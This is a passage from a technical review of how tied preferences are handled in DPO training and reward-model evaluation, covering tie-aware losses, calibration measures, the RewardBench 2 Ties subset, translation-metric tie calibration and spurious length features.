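The slopes of these losses have a simple form. If w and l are the probabilities that the model currently gives to a win and a loss for the first answer, a recorded tie pushes Δ by

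DPO-RK: l − w

DPO-D: (l − w) / 2.

When the model favours the first answer, w is larger than l, so the push is negative and the gap narrows. When Δ is 0, the push is zero. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) derive an equivalent formula for Rao-Kupper in *TODO*.

A tie-aware loss differs most from ordinary DPO at the start of training. The policy normally starts identical to the reference model, so Δ is 0 for every pair. A tied pair then has no effect under the tie-aware loss until the decisive pairs have moved the policy, whereas under ordinary DPO it immediately pushes the policy towards whichever answer the data lists as the winner. The gradient of the ordinary DPO loss with respect to Δ has magnitude 0.5 at this point.

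TODO (Guo and colleagues), TDPO (Liu, Ge and Zhu) and DPO-RK all use the same Rao-Kupper loss but differ in the tie parameter, ν. The table shows what each choice of ν implies for equally good answers, for a win when Δ is 0, and for a tie when Δ has drifted to 1.

| Loss | ν | Equal answers tie | Push from a win at Δ = 0 | Push from a tie at Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | none | never | +0.50 | no tie outcome |
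| TODO | 1.65 | 24% | +0.62 | −0.44 |
| DPO-RK | 3 | 50% | +0.75 | −0.37 |
| TDPO | 5 | 67% | +0.83 | −0.28 |
| DPO-D | 1 | 50% | +0.50 | −0.12 |

All three Rao-Kupper versions push the policy harder on decisive pairs than ordinary DPO does, so a policy trained with one of them could beat one trained with ordinary DPO even if the ties contributed nothing.

### Less drift for the same quality

For translation, Chen and colleagues sampled eight outputs for each source text, scored them, and treated the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. They trained policies with ordinary DPO on clear preferences alone, and with both ordinary DPO and each tie-aware loss on clear and tied pairs together. They ran a similar comparison on summaries. They ran each method at several values of β and plotted task performance against KL divergence from the reference model.

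Adding ties to ordinary DPO lowered task performance and kept the policy nearer the reference model. During training on Chinese-to-English translation, the objectives for tied and clear pairs conflicted, with the loss on tied pairs rising as the loss on clear pairs fell. Reward gaps on tied pairs hardly changed, and gaps on clear pairs grew much less than they did without the ties.

The tie-aware losses avoided the decline. Their policies performed about as well as those trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, but with a smaller KL divergence from the reference model. A developer can also keep ordinary DPO closer to the reference model by raising β, but the curves show that the tie-aware policies performed better at the same divergence.

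Ties limit drift from the reference model because the ideal policy keeps that model's odds between two answers when Δ is 0. Training on a tie therefore teaches the policy to keep those odds, and a dataset with many ties does this for many pairs of answers.

This comparison is close to the choice a developer faces, because it added ties to the clear preferences without replacing any. It shows that a developer can keep ties without losing quality if the loss function accounts for them. It gives less reason to collect new ties, because the gain in this test was a policy that stayed closer to its starting point, and the value of that depends on what the policy would have lost by moving further.

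Other evidence also suggests that the loss function causes the damage. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, report that pairs that differ only slightly in quality can destabilise training with preference-based losses but still contain useful supervision. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* proposes deliberately training ordinary DPO on pairs of equally good responses, with random or two-way labels, to weaken a spurious feature.

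The main experiment by Liu, Ge and Zhu is also best read as a test of what ties do to ordinary DPO. They used two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, to label whether the two replies in each pair of Anthropic's public data were equally good. The models labelled so few pairs as ties that training on the full dataset would have shown almost no effect, so the researchers built smaller training sets with different shares of ties. They then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, once with ordinary DPO and once with TDPO. They used one of the two labelling models to mark the ties and the other to judge which policy gave the more helpful answers.

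TDPO's win rate against ordinary DPO rose with the share of ties and was clearly above 50% when the training set contained only ties. With Llama as labeller and Qwen as judge, TDPO won more than half the time whenever ties made up more than a fifth of the data. It did slightly worse with Qwen as labeller and Llama as judge. Liu, Ge and Zhu suspect this is because Qwen labelled too many pairs as ties.

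The result on the all-ties dataset is good evidence against forcing a winner on tied pairs, but it doesn't show that TDPO is better than dropping them. If training starts at the reference model, Δ is 0 for every pair, and a tie at Δ = 0 contributes no gradient, so in principle TDPO leaves the policy unchanged. The experiment therefore compares an untrained policy with one that ordinary DPO has trained on winners that were hardly better than the losers, and the untrained policy does better. Dropping all the ties would have left no training data and produced the same untrained policy.

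### Ties between correct answers

The final version of the paper by Chen and colleagues adds two tests in which tie-aware training improved task performance. One used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with a single right answer. The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solved 70.9% of the test problems. When all eight sampled solutions to a training problem were correct, the team picked two at random as a tied pair. After one pass through the data, the tie-aware policies solved more test problems than ordinary DPO did. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the policies keeping more of what the model already got right.

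The explanation is plausible because ordinary DPO needs a wrong solution to serve as the loser, so it leaves out problems that the model always solves and trains only on those it sometimes gets wrong. Including ties brings the easy problems back into the data. The ties also have unusually clear labels, since two correct solutions are equal if only correctness counts.

But a tie protects correct answers only indirectly. It constrains the balance between two solutions but not how likely either is overall. If training makes both correct solutions half as likely, each solution's reward falls by the same amount, Δ stays at 0, and the loss on the pair does not change. A developer who wants to preserve correct answers could instead train the policy to reproduce them directly, and a comparison with that simpler method would show whether ties provide any additional benefit.

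The other new test was on Chinese-to-English translation, using the ALMA-R preference dataset. A pair counted as tied if different quality metrics ranked its two translations in opposite orders. The team tried five values of β for each loss and reported the best result. The tie-aware policies beat ordinary DPO on every metric.

These ties come from disagreement between metrics, not indifference. One metric may reward fluency and another fidelity to the source, so each may give a different translation a clearly higher score. Treating the pair as a tie still makes sense for a developer who wants to improve all the metrics at once, because training towards either translation would probably raise one metric and lower another. The test therefore supports using ties to avoid training towards either translation when the metrics disagree. It does not show whether ties from judges who see no difference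 between two translations would be equally useful.

### Gains that may not come from ties

Guo and colleagues took their ties from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated ratings. They counted two answers as tied if GPT-4 had given them the same overall score, a weighted combination of helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well the answer expresses its confidence. In one pair, a user asks what Ninette de Valois's profession was. Both answers describe her as a dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet, and both score 8.5. One adds "Confidence: 95%", and a widely used version of the dataset lists that one as the winner.

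Two answers can get the same total score even though one is more helpful and the other more truthful. A person who cares mainly about truth would not call them a tie.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on sets of 20,000 pairs in which 0, 10, 20 or 30% were ties. They then checked how often each policy's implied reward was higher for the better answer, on 1,500 decisive pairs from the same source and on RewardBench. TODO beat ordinary DPO on both tests with both models. Accuracies ranged from roughly 70 to 76%, so the differences were a few percentage points at most. They also report better results for TODO on MT Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo scored the conversations, and on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

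The accuracy test was fair to ordinary DPO. A prediction counted as correct only if a win for the better answer was the most likely of the three outcomes. With ν at 1.65, a tie is never the most likely outcome, even between equal answers, so the test was no stricter for TODO than for DPO. Under both methods, a prediction was correct only when the better answer had the higher reward.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the ties, because TODO also did better than ordinary DPO when the training data contained none. Without ties, TODO's loss is −log σ(Δ − 0.5), which is ordinary DPO with a fixed margin of 0.5. Guo and colleagues suggest that the margin makes training more robust to noisy labels. Whatever the reason, some of TODO's advantage on the mixed datasets must come from the margin, which a developer could use without keeping any ties.

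Another complication is that the training sets had a fixed size, so each tie replaced a decisive pair. In practice, a developer with 20,000 labels, 30% of them ties, has to choose between training on all 20,000 with the ties labelled as ties and training on only the 14,000 decisive pairs. Ordinary DPO in this experiment instead trained on all 20,000 and assigned each tie a nominal winner, which Chen and colleagues had already found harmful.

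Liu, Ge and Zhu tested their bias correction with no labelled ties. They used Anthropic's data unchanged, assumed that hidden ties had been settled by a coin flip, and added a correction for the resulting bias to the DPO loss. The table shows how often Pythia-160M, a very small model, ranked test pairs correctly after this training. When ν is 1, the correction vanishes and the method is ordinary DPO.

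| ν | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% |
| 2 | 55.8% |
| 5 | 60.4% |
| 10 | 59.6% |

Liu, Ge and Zhu describe the best result as an improvement of more than 10%, which is the relative gain; the absolute gain is 7.1 percentage points. All four accuracies match multiples of 1/240 to four decimal places, so the test set may have contained only 240 pairs. If so, each accuracy has a margin of error of about six points either way, and chance could explain the difference.

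If the gain is real, the correction may have worked by effectively increasing β. Removing the bias is unlikely to be the cause, because the algorithm seems to apply the correction in the wrong direction, as the section on bias explained. With ν at 5, the algorithm multiplies small gaps by 1.8 before they enter the loss, which for those gaps is the same as raising β from 0.1 to 0.18. The team kept β at 0.1 in every run, so they never tested ordinary DPO with a larger value.

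They also tested the correction on Pythia-2.8B, with ν at 5. The corrected policy's answers beat ordinary DPO's in 55.8% of comparisons judged by Llama and 53.7% of those judged by Qwen, excluding ties, which both judges could declare. The paper argues for keeping ties but doesn't report how many the judges declared, which makes these win rates harder to interpret. If half of the pairs were ties, for example, a win rate of 55.8% would mean about 28 wins and 22 losses in every 100 comparisons.

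### Recognising a tie

Training on ties should at least make ties easier to identify from a policy's implied reward. Chen and colleagues tested this on new Chinese-to-English pairs, half of them ties, built the same way as the training pairs. They labelled each pair "clear" or "tied" from the policy's reward gap, using a rule from either the Rao-Kupper or the Davidson model. The table gives the share of correct labels with β at 0.1.

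| Rule | Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| Rao-Kupper | DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Rao-Kupper | DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| Davidson | DPO, clear pairs only | 84.4% | 46.3% | 65.3% |
| Davidson | DPO, clear and tied pairs | 59.1% | 82.8% | 71.0% |
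| Davidson | DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 79.6% | 67.9% | 73.8% |

Policies trained without ties missed most tied pairs. Adding ties to the training data for ordinary DPO produced about half of the overall improvement under the Rao-Kupper rule and two thirds under Davidson's, so the data mattered at least as much as the loss. DPO-RK identified more than twice as many ties as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, but was 12.6 points less accurate on clear pairs.

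Part of the difference may come from the labelling rule. If the rule picks the most likely outcome, it labels a pair as tied when the reward gap is below 0.85 under Rao-Kupper, or below 1.39 under Davidson. Ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs learned much larger gaps than the tie-aware losses did, so a fixed cut-off was narrow relative to its gaps. Switching from the Rao-Kupper rule to Davidson's wider one raised ordinary DPO's accuracy on ties by 13.2 points and lowered its accuracy on clear pairs by only 2.7 points. A cut-off suited to its larger gaps might have helped it further.

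A smaller β also helped. With DPO-RK, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raised overall accuracy from 58.5% to 73.1%. Strong anchoring to the reference model apparently makes it harder for a policy to learn which pairs differ in quality, even though anchoring is one of the supposed benefits of training on ties.

### Ties in a tournament of arguments

More recent work uses the Rao-Kupper model with a tournament instead of a trained reward model. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and judged all 28 pairs itself, once in each order. A pair counted as a tie if the model's choice changed with the order. The Rao-Kupper model converted the results into a strength for each argument. Training then compared each argument's reward, after a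 length penalty, with the average of its seven rivals, and made the stronger arguments more likely.

The tie model has an obvious use with a small judge, because the judge's verdicts are often inconsistent. On 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated, the untrained Gemma model left 33.5% of pairs unresolved, nearly all because its choice depended on the order of the arguments. Many of these ties are false, since the verdict flipped on 22.7% of the pairs that people thought had the clearest winner, compared with 35.1% of those they considered closest. A Gemma model with 31 billion parameters flipped on only 2.6% of the clearest pairs.

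The problem grew as training went on, since the judge and the policy are the same model. By the end, the judge left 47.3% of the pairs unresolved. Ties that reflect a weak judge bring the strengths assigned to unequal arguments closer together, so the difference in reward between good and poor arguments keeps shrinking.

The trained policy became more consistent on new dilemmas. Swapping the order of the two options in a highly ambiguous case changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. Its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Neither result is strong evidence about ties, because the team's two further experiments varied the source of the dilemmas and the treatment of the model's private reasoning, but not the tie model.

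Ties also matter less in a tournament than in most preference datasets, because each argument is compared with seven others, and the comparisons with a clear winner could usually be used to rank two arguments that tied.

### Ties that people declared

None of the ties in these training runs came from a person who read two answers and recorded that neither was better. They came from close scores, conflicting metrics, equal ratings by GPT-4, a yes from a language model, pairs of correct solutions, or verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. Some of these labels are probably cleaner than human ones. Bored annotators can mark ties carelessly, which doesn't happen with a metric, and two correct solutions to an arithmetic problem are equal by a standard that nobody disputes. Policies trained on human ties might therefore gain less.

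Developers have trained on human ties, but usually without measuring what the ties added. Christiano and colleagues and the WebGPT team labelled each tie as half a win for each option, and Frick and colleagues used tie votes from Chatbot Arena to score chatbots.

The closest test on human labels is Zhang and colleagues' model of disagreement. It learned from recorded ties but picked the preferred answer only about as often as Bradley-Terry. The model also made other changes, including representing each reward as a distribution, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of training on ties.

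Most of the evidence on separate reward models shows no consistent gain in accuracy from training on ties. Liu, Pan and colleagues found none when they varied the share of simulated ties, and neither did *RENEW*. In Tang and colleagues' study of chatbot ratings, training on human draws did some harm.

A convincing experiment would start from pairs that people had judged with the option to call a tie. It would train one policy on the decisive pairs alone, a second on all the pairs with ties labelled as half-wins, and a third on all the pairs with a tie-aware loss. A fourth would use the tie-aware loss on the decisive pairs alone, to separate the effect of the ties from the effect of the margin. The experimenters would need to choose β separately for each method and let the people comparing the finished policies call ties too.

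## Calibration: do equally good answers get equal scores?

When a well-calibrated reward model gives an answer an 80% chance of winning, that answer wins about 80% of the time. A reward model trained without ties can be perfectly calibrated on decisive pairs but badly calibrated when ties are included.

### One model, two results

In the earlier worked case, judges follow the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3, and the true Δ of a pair is 1. A developer drops the ties and trains a Bradley-Terry model on the remaining verdicts.

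| Outcome | Model's prediction | Frequency among decisive verdicts | Frequency among all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer wins | 81% | 81% | 48% |
| Tie | 0% | none recorded | 42% |
| Worse answer wins | 19% | 19% | 11% |

The predictions match the decisive verdicts exactly, but the better answer wins only 48% of all comparisons. Correcting the inflated reward difference to the true Δ of 1 would still give a predicted 73% chance of winning, because the Bradley-Terry formula assigns no probability to ties.

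The model also cannot distinguish a clear improvement from one that few people care about. Suppose 100 judges compare two answers, and 80 choose the first and 20 the second. For another pair, 8 choose the first, 2 choose the second and 90 declare a tie. Once the developer drops the ties, the first answer wins 80% of the time in both cases.

### Measuring calibration with two outcomes

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the predictions into bins, such as 70 to 80% and 80 to 90%, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency:

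ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |average prediction − observed frequency|.

*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that estimate their uncertainty, includes every pair of answers twice, once in each order and with opposite labels. This stops the result from depending on which answer comes first. But a model that gives every answer the same reward then has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, since it always predicts 50% and the first answer wins in half of the entries. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns of this weakness in measures that use bins.

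The Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the result, does not have this weakness. Lower scores are better. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the model with equal rewards scores 0.25, and the Bradley-Terry model in the worked case scores 0.15 on decisive verdicts.

Recent studies of reward model calibration mostly use pairs in which one answer is preferred. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on ordinary conversations with chatbots and then converts each score gap into a confidence, σ(a × gap + b). Its developers fitted a and b on half of a benchmark's pairs and measured an ECE of 2.76% on the other half. This error is low, but every pair had a chosen and a rejected answer, so the result doesn't show how the model scores two equally good ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also measures calibration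 only on two-way preferences.

Checking calibration only on pairs where judges picked a winner can reveal some false differences in score. Suppose a reward model scores one of two equally good answers 2 points higher, so it predicts that this answer will win 88% of the time. If judges call half of such comparisons ties, the other half will split evenly and the model will look overconfident. But if they call 95% of them ties, only 5 comparisons in 100 are left for detecting the error.

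Pairwise accuracy, the share of decisive pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher reward, is even less informative. It depends only on the sign of the reward gap Δ, so gaps of 0.01 and 5 count the same. Two reward models can have identical accuracy even if one gives tied answers nearly equal rewards and the other gives them very different rewards.

Discarding ties can remove many comparisons. *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute* (2024) gives 40% as an example of how often two answers from the same model tie. Its method, which was trained on those ties, predicts the chance that an answer would "win or tie" against another attempt by the same model. If that chance is high, further attempts are probably a waste.

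### Measuring calibration with three outcomes

If the test data include ties, a researcher can check the predicted probability of each outcome separately. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) does this for rankings, comparing the predicted probability of each possible order with how often that order occurs. In the worked case, the same method gives errors of 34 percentage points for wins, 42 for ties and 8 for losses.

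A single score can also cover all three outcomes. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the discrete ranked probability score:

score = (P(loss) − A)² + (P(loss) + P(tie) − B)².

Here A is 1 if the first answer lost and 0 otherwise, and B is 1 if it lost or tied and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The order of the outcomes matters, so a forecast that gives a win probability 1 scores 1 if the result is a tie and 2 if it is a loss.

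In the worked case, a forecast with the true probabilities has an expected score of 0.35, the best possible, while the Bradley-Terry forecast has one of 0.47. The two forecasts would be indistinguishable on decisive verdicts alone, because removing ties from the true probabilities also leaves 81% and 19%.

### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

A benchmark can also test directly whether equally good answers get similar scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a subset of 102 prompts that each have several correct answers. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a question with seven correct answers and many wrong ones.

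The Ties score is a weighted combination of two tests. The first requires every correct answer to have a higher reward than every wrong answer:

lowest correct reward > highest wrong reward.

The second requires the gap between correct and wrong answers to exceed the spread among the correct ones:

lowest correct − highest wrong > highest correct − lowest correct.

The table applies these tests to invented rewards from two models.

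| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Green | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Violet | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Gap between correct and wrong | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Spread among correct | 0.9 | 2.8 |

Both models rank all the correct colours above brown, which is wrong, but only Model A passes the second test. Model B's scores for red and violet are further apart than its scores for violet and brown, so a policy trained on its rewards would gain more by switching from violet to red than by correcting brown to violet.

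Passing both tests does not mean that correct answers get equal rewards. Model A still scores red 0.9 higher than violet. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of red over violet by about 8,100. The tests also don't depend on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten would not change the result. They are useful for finding arbitrary preferences that are large compared with the value of being right, but they don't measure calibration in the strict sense.

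Malik and colleagues' results show that a high overall score does not guarantee a high Ties score. The last column averages the published scores for the benchmark's other five subsets.

| Model | Ties | Average, all six subsets | Average without Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| LMUnit-Llama-3.1-70B | 90.6 | 80.5 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1 | 79.5 | 79.2 |
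| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 78.4 | 79.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 88.3 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 75.4 | 77.0 |

Small differences in the Ties column mean little. With 102 prompts, a simple pass rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight points.

The Llama-3.1-70B model in the table is one of the team's own. It is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs with a winner, so a reward model can do well on this subset without training on ties. However, the choice of pairs made a big difference. Starting from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the team's best model scored 62.4 with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both. The training settings mattered too. With a high learning rate, one model's Ties score fell from 40.3 after one pass through the data to 31.1 after three. With a lower rate, it rose from 51.7 to 58.2.

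The subset covers the easiest kind of tie to define, in which several short answers are correct. Results on it are weak evidence of how a model would score two long essays that readers value equally for different reasons. Scores on the subset were less closely related than scores on most other subsets to how well a reward model picked the best of 16 answers on other benchmarks. Malik and colleagues point out that those benchmarks do not test how a model handles ties.

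Some later users of the benchmark omit the Ties subset. The Hugging Face leaderboard averages all six subsets, but *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports and averages only the other five. Its method gives an AI judge written instructions for choosing the single best response, which may explain the omission, since a prompt with seven correct answers has no single best one. Its top average, 86.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, is therefore more comparable to the last column of the table than to the official average. Omitting the subset can also change rankings, as it moves LMUnit-Llama-3.1-70B from above Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to below it.

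### How translation researchers score ties

Machine translation researchers faced the same problem earlier. They score translations with programs called metrics, and the annual WMT conference compares those scores with human ones. For years it mainly used versions of Kendall's τ, which measures how often a metric and a human rank two translations in the same order. The versions differ in how they treat ties.

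*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) showed that this choice could decide which metric looked best. In the 2022 data, expert annotators marked errors in each translation, and 42% to 53% of pairs had equal scores, depending on the languages. Most of those ties were between two error-free translations.

Their example has six translations with human error scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It correctly ranks every pair with different human scores, but it gets six pairs wrong because it separates the four perfect translations. Three versions of τ that WMT had used give the second metric a perfect 1.0 and the first only 0.78. The second metric is like a reward model that has perfect pairwise accuracy but large gaps between equally good answers.

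Adding ties could also improve a metric's results. Some versions of τ are undefined when a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, and WMT left such sentences out of the average. Rounding a metric's scores could therefore remove the hardest sentences from its test. Another version counted each tie as an error, so breaking ties at random could improve the results of metrics that produced many of them. GEMBA-GPT-4, which uses a language model to score translations, ranked first under one version of τ and fifteenth under another.

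Deutsch and colleagues replaced τ with a pairwise accuracy that includes ties:

accuracy = (pairs ranked correctly + ties predicted correctly) / all pairs.

By this measure, the two metrics in their example score 93% and 60%. But most metrics produce decimal scores that almost never match exactly, so they would get no credit for ties. Tie calibration therefore treats any two scores less than ε apart as equal. It tries every observed gap between scores as ε and keeps the value that gives the highest accuracy.

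Suppose six pairs have score gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.5. People call the pairs with gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 ties, and agree with the metric about the winner of the other three. With no threshold, the metric gets three of the six right. With a threshold ε of 0.3 it gets five right, and with ε at 0.7 it gets four, because it now wrongly calls the pairs with gaps of 0.4 and 0.5 ties.

Tie calibration chooses a cut-off for three-way verdicts. Despite its name, it does not produce calibrated probabilities. The resulting accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. On English-to-German translations in 2022, the best metric reached 60.5%, but calling every pair a tie would have scored 53.4%.

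Tie calibration is still in use. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), on Google's entries to that year's WMT evaluation task, uses it and describes it as part of a primary measure in the 2024 task. *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (2025) also uses it. *PEAR* (2026) reports tie-calibrated accuracy too, but uses only pairs without ties to compare its metric with MT-Ranker, which never predicts a tie.

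One of the inventors of tie-calibrated accuracy has since criticised it. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, object that it ignores the size of differences, so a trivial error that breaks a tie counts as much as a serious one. They tested a deliberately inadequate metric that scores translations without seeing the original text, and it ranked sixth of 26 under tie-calibrated accuracy. They propose measuring the correlation between a metric's score gaps and the human score gaps, which moved the inadequate metric down to sixteenth.

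The correlation needs no threshold, because a human tie is a gap of zero. It would suit reward models whose test data include graded preferences or ratings, but Dilanni and Deutsch acknowledge that one extreme score can distort it.

### Setting a threshold after training

A developer could train a reward model on decisive pairs, then set a threshold using a smaller set of judgments that includes ties. In the worked case, the correction for dropped ties converts the learned gap of 1.47 to the true gap of 1, and the Rao-Kupper formulas then give the right probability for each outcome. The developer only needs enough recorded ties to estimate ν. A sample of 1,000 independent judgments would measure a tie rate of 40% with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

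The best cut-off between a tie and a win depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Dadkhahi and colleagues count naming the wrong winner as an error of 2 and confusing a tie with a win as an error of 1. To minimise the expected error, the model should name a winner only when that answer has more than a 50% chance of winning. In the worked case, the best verdict is therefore a tie, although a win for the better answer is the most likely outcome. With ν at 3, the model should name a winner only if the true Δ exceeds 1.10, which corresponds to 1.61 on the inflated scale it learned from decisive pairs.

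A threshold chosen on one dataset may not suit another. Deutsch and colleagues chose thresholds for a metric on 2021 data and tested them on 2022 data, and vice versa. For English to German, accuracy changed by about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese to English, the thresholds transferred badly, probably because ties made up 23% of pairs in one year and 41% in the other. The team argues that choosing the threshold on the test set is still fair for comparing metrics, but a developer who wants to recognise ties in new data can't do that.

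Tie rates from AI judges can shift even more easily. Dadkhahi and colleagues gave language models 336 pairs of translations that people had called ties, using three slightly different prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 12.4% of the pairs as ties with one prompt and 37.6% with another.

Their own method adjusts for this after the judge has voted. They ask a language model for several verdicts on each pair and fit a three-parameter version of Davidson's model to a small labelled set. Its tie parameter rises when more of the votes on a pair are ties. Wizwand's *Reward Modeling Evaluation on Reward Bench Ties 2*, a page that collects published results, lists the method's pairwise accuracy with 12 votes as 91.8%, against 84.2% for a majority vote. This is good evidence for fitting a tie model after training, but it comes from a judge that could vote for a tie. A standard reward model gives only one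 number for each answer, which doesn't record how often judges would tie on a particular pair.

A threshold also leaves the scores unchanged. If a reward model scores two equally good answers 2 points apart, any threshold that treats them as a tie also treats every real difference smaller than 2 points as a tie. Training on ties can shrink the false gap without shrinking the real ones, which may partly explain why Chen and colleagues' tie-aware policies recognised ties better than policies trained without ties.

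A threshold also leaves the rewards themselves unchanged, so a policy trained on them still gains from a gap that the threshold labels as a tie. When the reward model is only used to pick one of several finished answers, a developer can choose at random among those scoring within the threshold ε of the best. For policy training, the developer would have to alter the rewards, for example by rounding them.

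Rounding can hide real differences, as coarse rating scales do. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that used only about 20 distinct scores and gave 67% of pairs identical ones. On a sample of 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 gave equal scores to 59.8% when it scored the answers separately, but called only 3.9% ties when it compared them directly. Direct comparison also raised its effective accuracy from 60.5% to 80.6%. Rounding can also create false differences, since rewards of 2.49 and 2.51 become 2 and 3 when rounded to whole numbers.

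## Spurious features and overoptimization

A false reward gap between two equally good answers does the most harm when it is systematic. If a reward model scores longer answers slightly higher, the policy can increase its reward on every prompt by writing more. Length is then a spurious feature because it correlates with being preferred in the training data but does not make an answer better.

Policy training magnifies such gaps exponentially. With β at 0.1, a false gap δ of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(δ/β), or about 148. If the reference model wrote each answer half the time, the trained policy would write the favoured one 99.3% of the time.

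Ties between answers that differ only in length or tone are direct evidence that these features should carry no reward. When annotators prefer one answer, the evidence is rarely as clean, because the two answers usually differ in content too.

### How training picks up the wrong feature

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse how DPO comes to reward spurious features. They separate these from causal features, the ones that do make an answer better, and treat the reward as a weighted sum of both. With one feature of each kind, say accuracy and length, the reward difference between winner and loser is

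Δ = w_c × d_c + w_s × d_s,

where d_c and d_s are the winner's lead in accuracy and in length, and w_c and w_s are the learned rewards for one unit of each. The analysis assumes that Δ stays small, so that the logistic curve is nearly straight. The result then takes three steps:

1. Each pair pushes the weights with a strength of σ(−Δ), which is roughly 1/2 − Δ/4.
2. Training settles where the average push on each weight is zero. Write μ_c and μ_s for the average values of d_c and d_s, scale both features so that their average square is 1, and call their average product ρ. The conditions are w_c + ρw_s = 2μ_c and ρw_c + w_s = 2μ_s.
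3. Solving for the reward for length gives w_s = 2(μ_s − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ²).

A reward for length can therefore come from mean bias in the data, where winners are longer on average (μ_s ≠ 0), or from leakage, where length correlates with accuracy (ρ ≠ 0). The table shows the effect of each when μ_c = 0.2.

| Winners' average lead in length, μ_s | ρ | Learned reward for length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | +0.20 |
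| 0 | 0.5 | −0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Leakage alone makes the model penalise length, because longer answers here tend to be more accurate but do not win more often.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues split the error on new data into a part that shrinks as the training set grows and a part that depends only on the weights an infinite training set would produce. If length and quality no longer go together after training, more training data of the same kind does not remove the second part.

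### When the two channels cancel

The last row of the table arises when judges follow a Bradley-Terry model and respond only to accuracy, so that the better answer wins with probability σ(w × d_c) for some true weight w. When gaps are small, the average winner-minus-loser difference in each feature is w/2 times the average product of d_c and that feature's gap. This gives μ_c = w/2 and μ_s = ρw/2, so μ_s = ρμ_c and the learned reward for length is zero.

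The same holds with many features. In the paper's notation, the labels give μ = (β/2)Σθ†, where Σ is the matrix of average products of feature differences and θ† is the vector of true weights. The learned weights, (2/β)Σ⁻¹μ, therefore equal θ†, which is zero on the spurious features. This result doesn't require small gaps, because the true model is one of those that training can choose, and with unlimited data no other model has a lower average log-loss.

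The theorem states that mean bias or leakage "generically" produces a spurious weight. The proof allows for exact cancellation but excludes it because it covers a vanishingly small share of all combinations of μ and Σ. This assumes that μ and Σ vary independently, but the judges' behaviour links them, and the cancellation is exact under the textbook model of an unbiased judge.

One of the paper's simulations has judges of this kind, with 10,000 pairs and correlated features. The spurious weight rose early in training, overshot and then drifted down. This fits the derivation, since the first steps follow μ_s and only later steps undo them. The final weight was still higher than predicted, which the team attributes to gaps too large for the linear approximation. In another simulation, the listed settings also make labels depend only on causal features, yet accuracy settled just below chance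 when the team reversed the spurious feature. This result is harder to explain, but the spurious feature may have carried information about the labels in a way the listed settings do not show.

The theorem's conclusion does hold in several realistic situations:

- The reward model sees quality only imperfectly, so that length helps it to predict the winner.
- Judges themselves like longer answers.
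- Training stops before the model has unlearned the feature, or a penalty on large weights spreads the reward over correlated features.

Imperfect information about quality is probably the most important of these, because no reward model can measure directly how good an answer is. Suppose the judge responds to true quality, and the model has two noisy signals of it, an estimate of accuracy and the answer's length. If both are equally noisy, the best prediction weights them equally. When the difference in quality and both noise terms have the same variance, using length as well as accuracy raises the share of pairs ranked correctly from 75% to 80%. If length later becomes associated with poor quality instead, the two signals cancel and the model does no better than chance.

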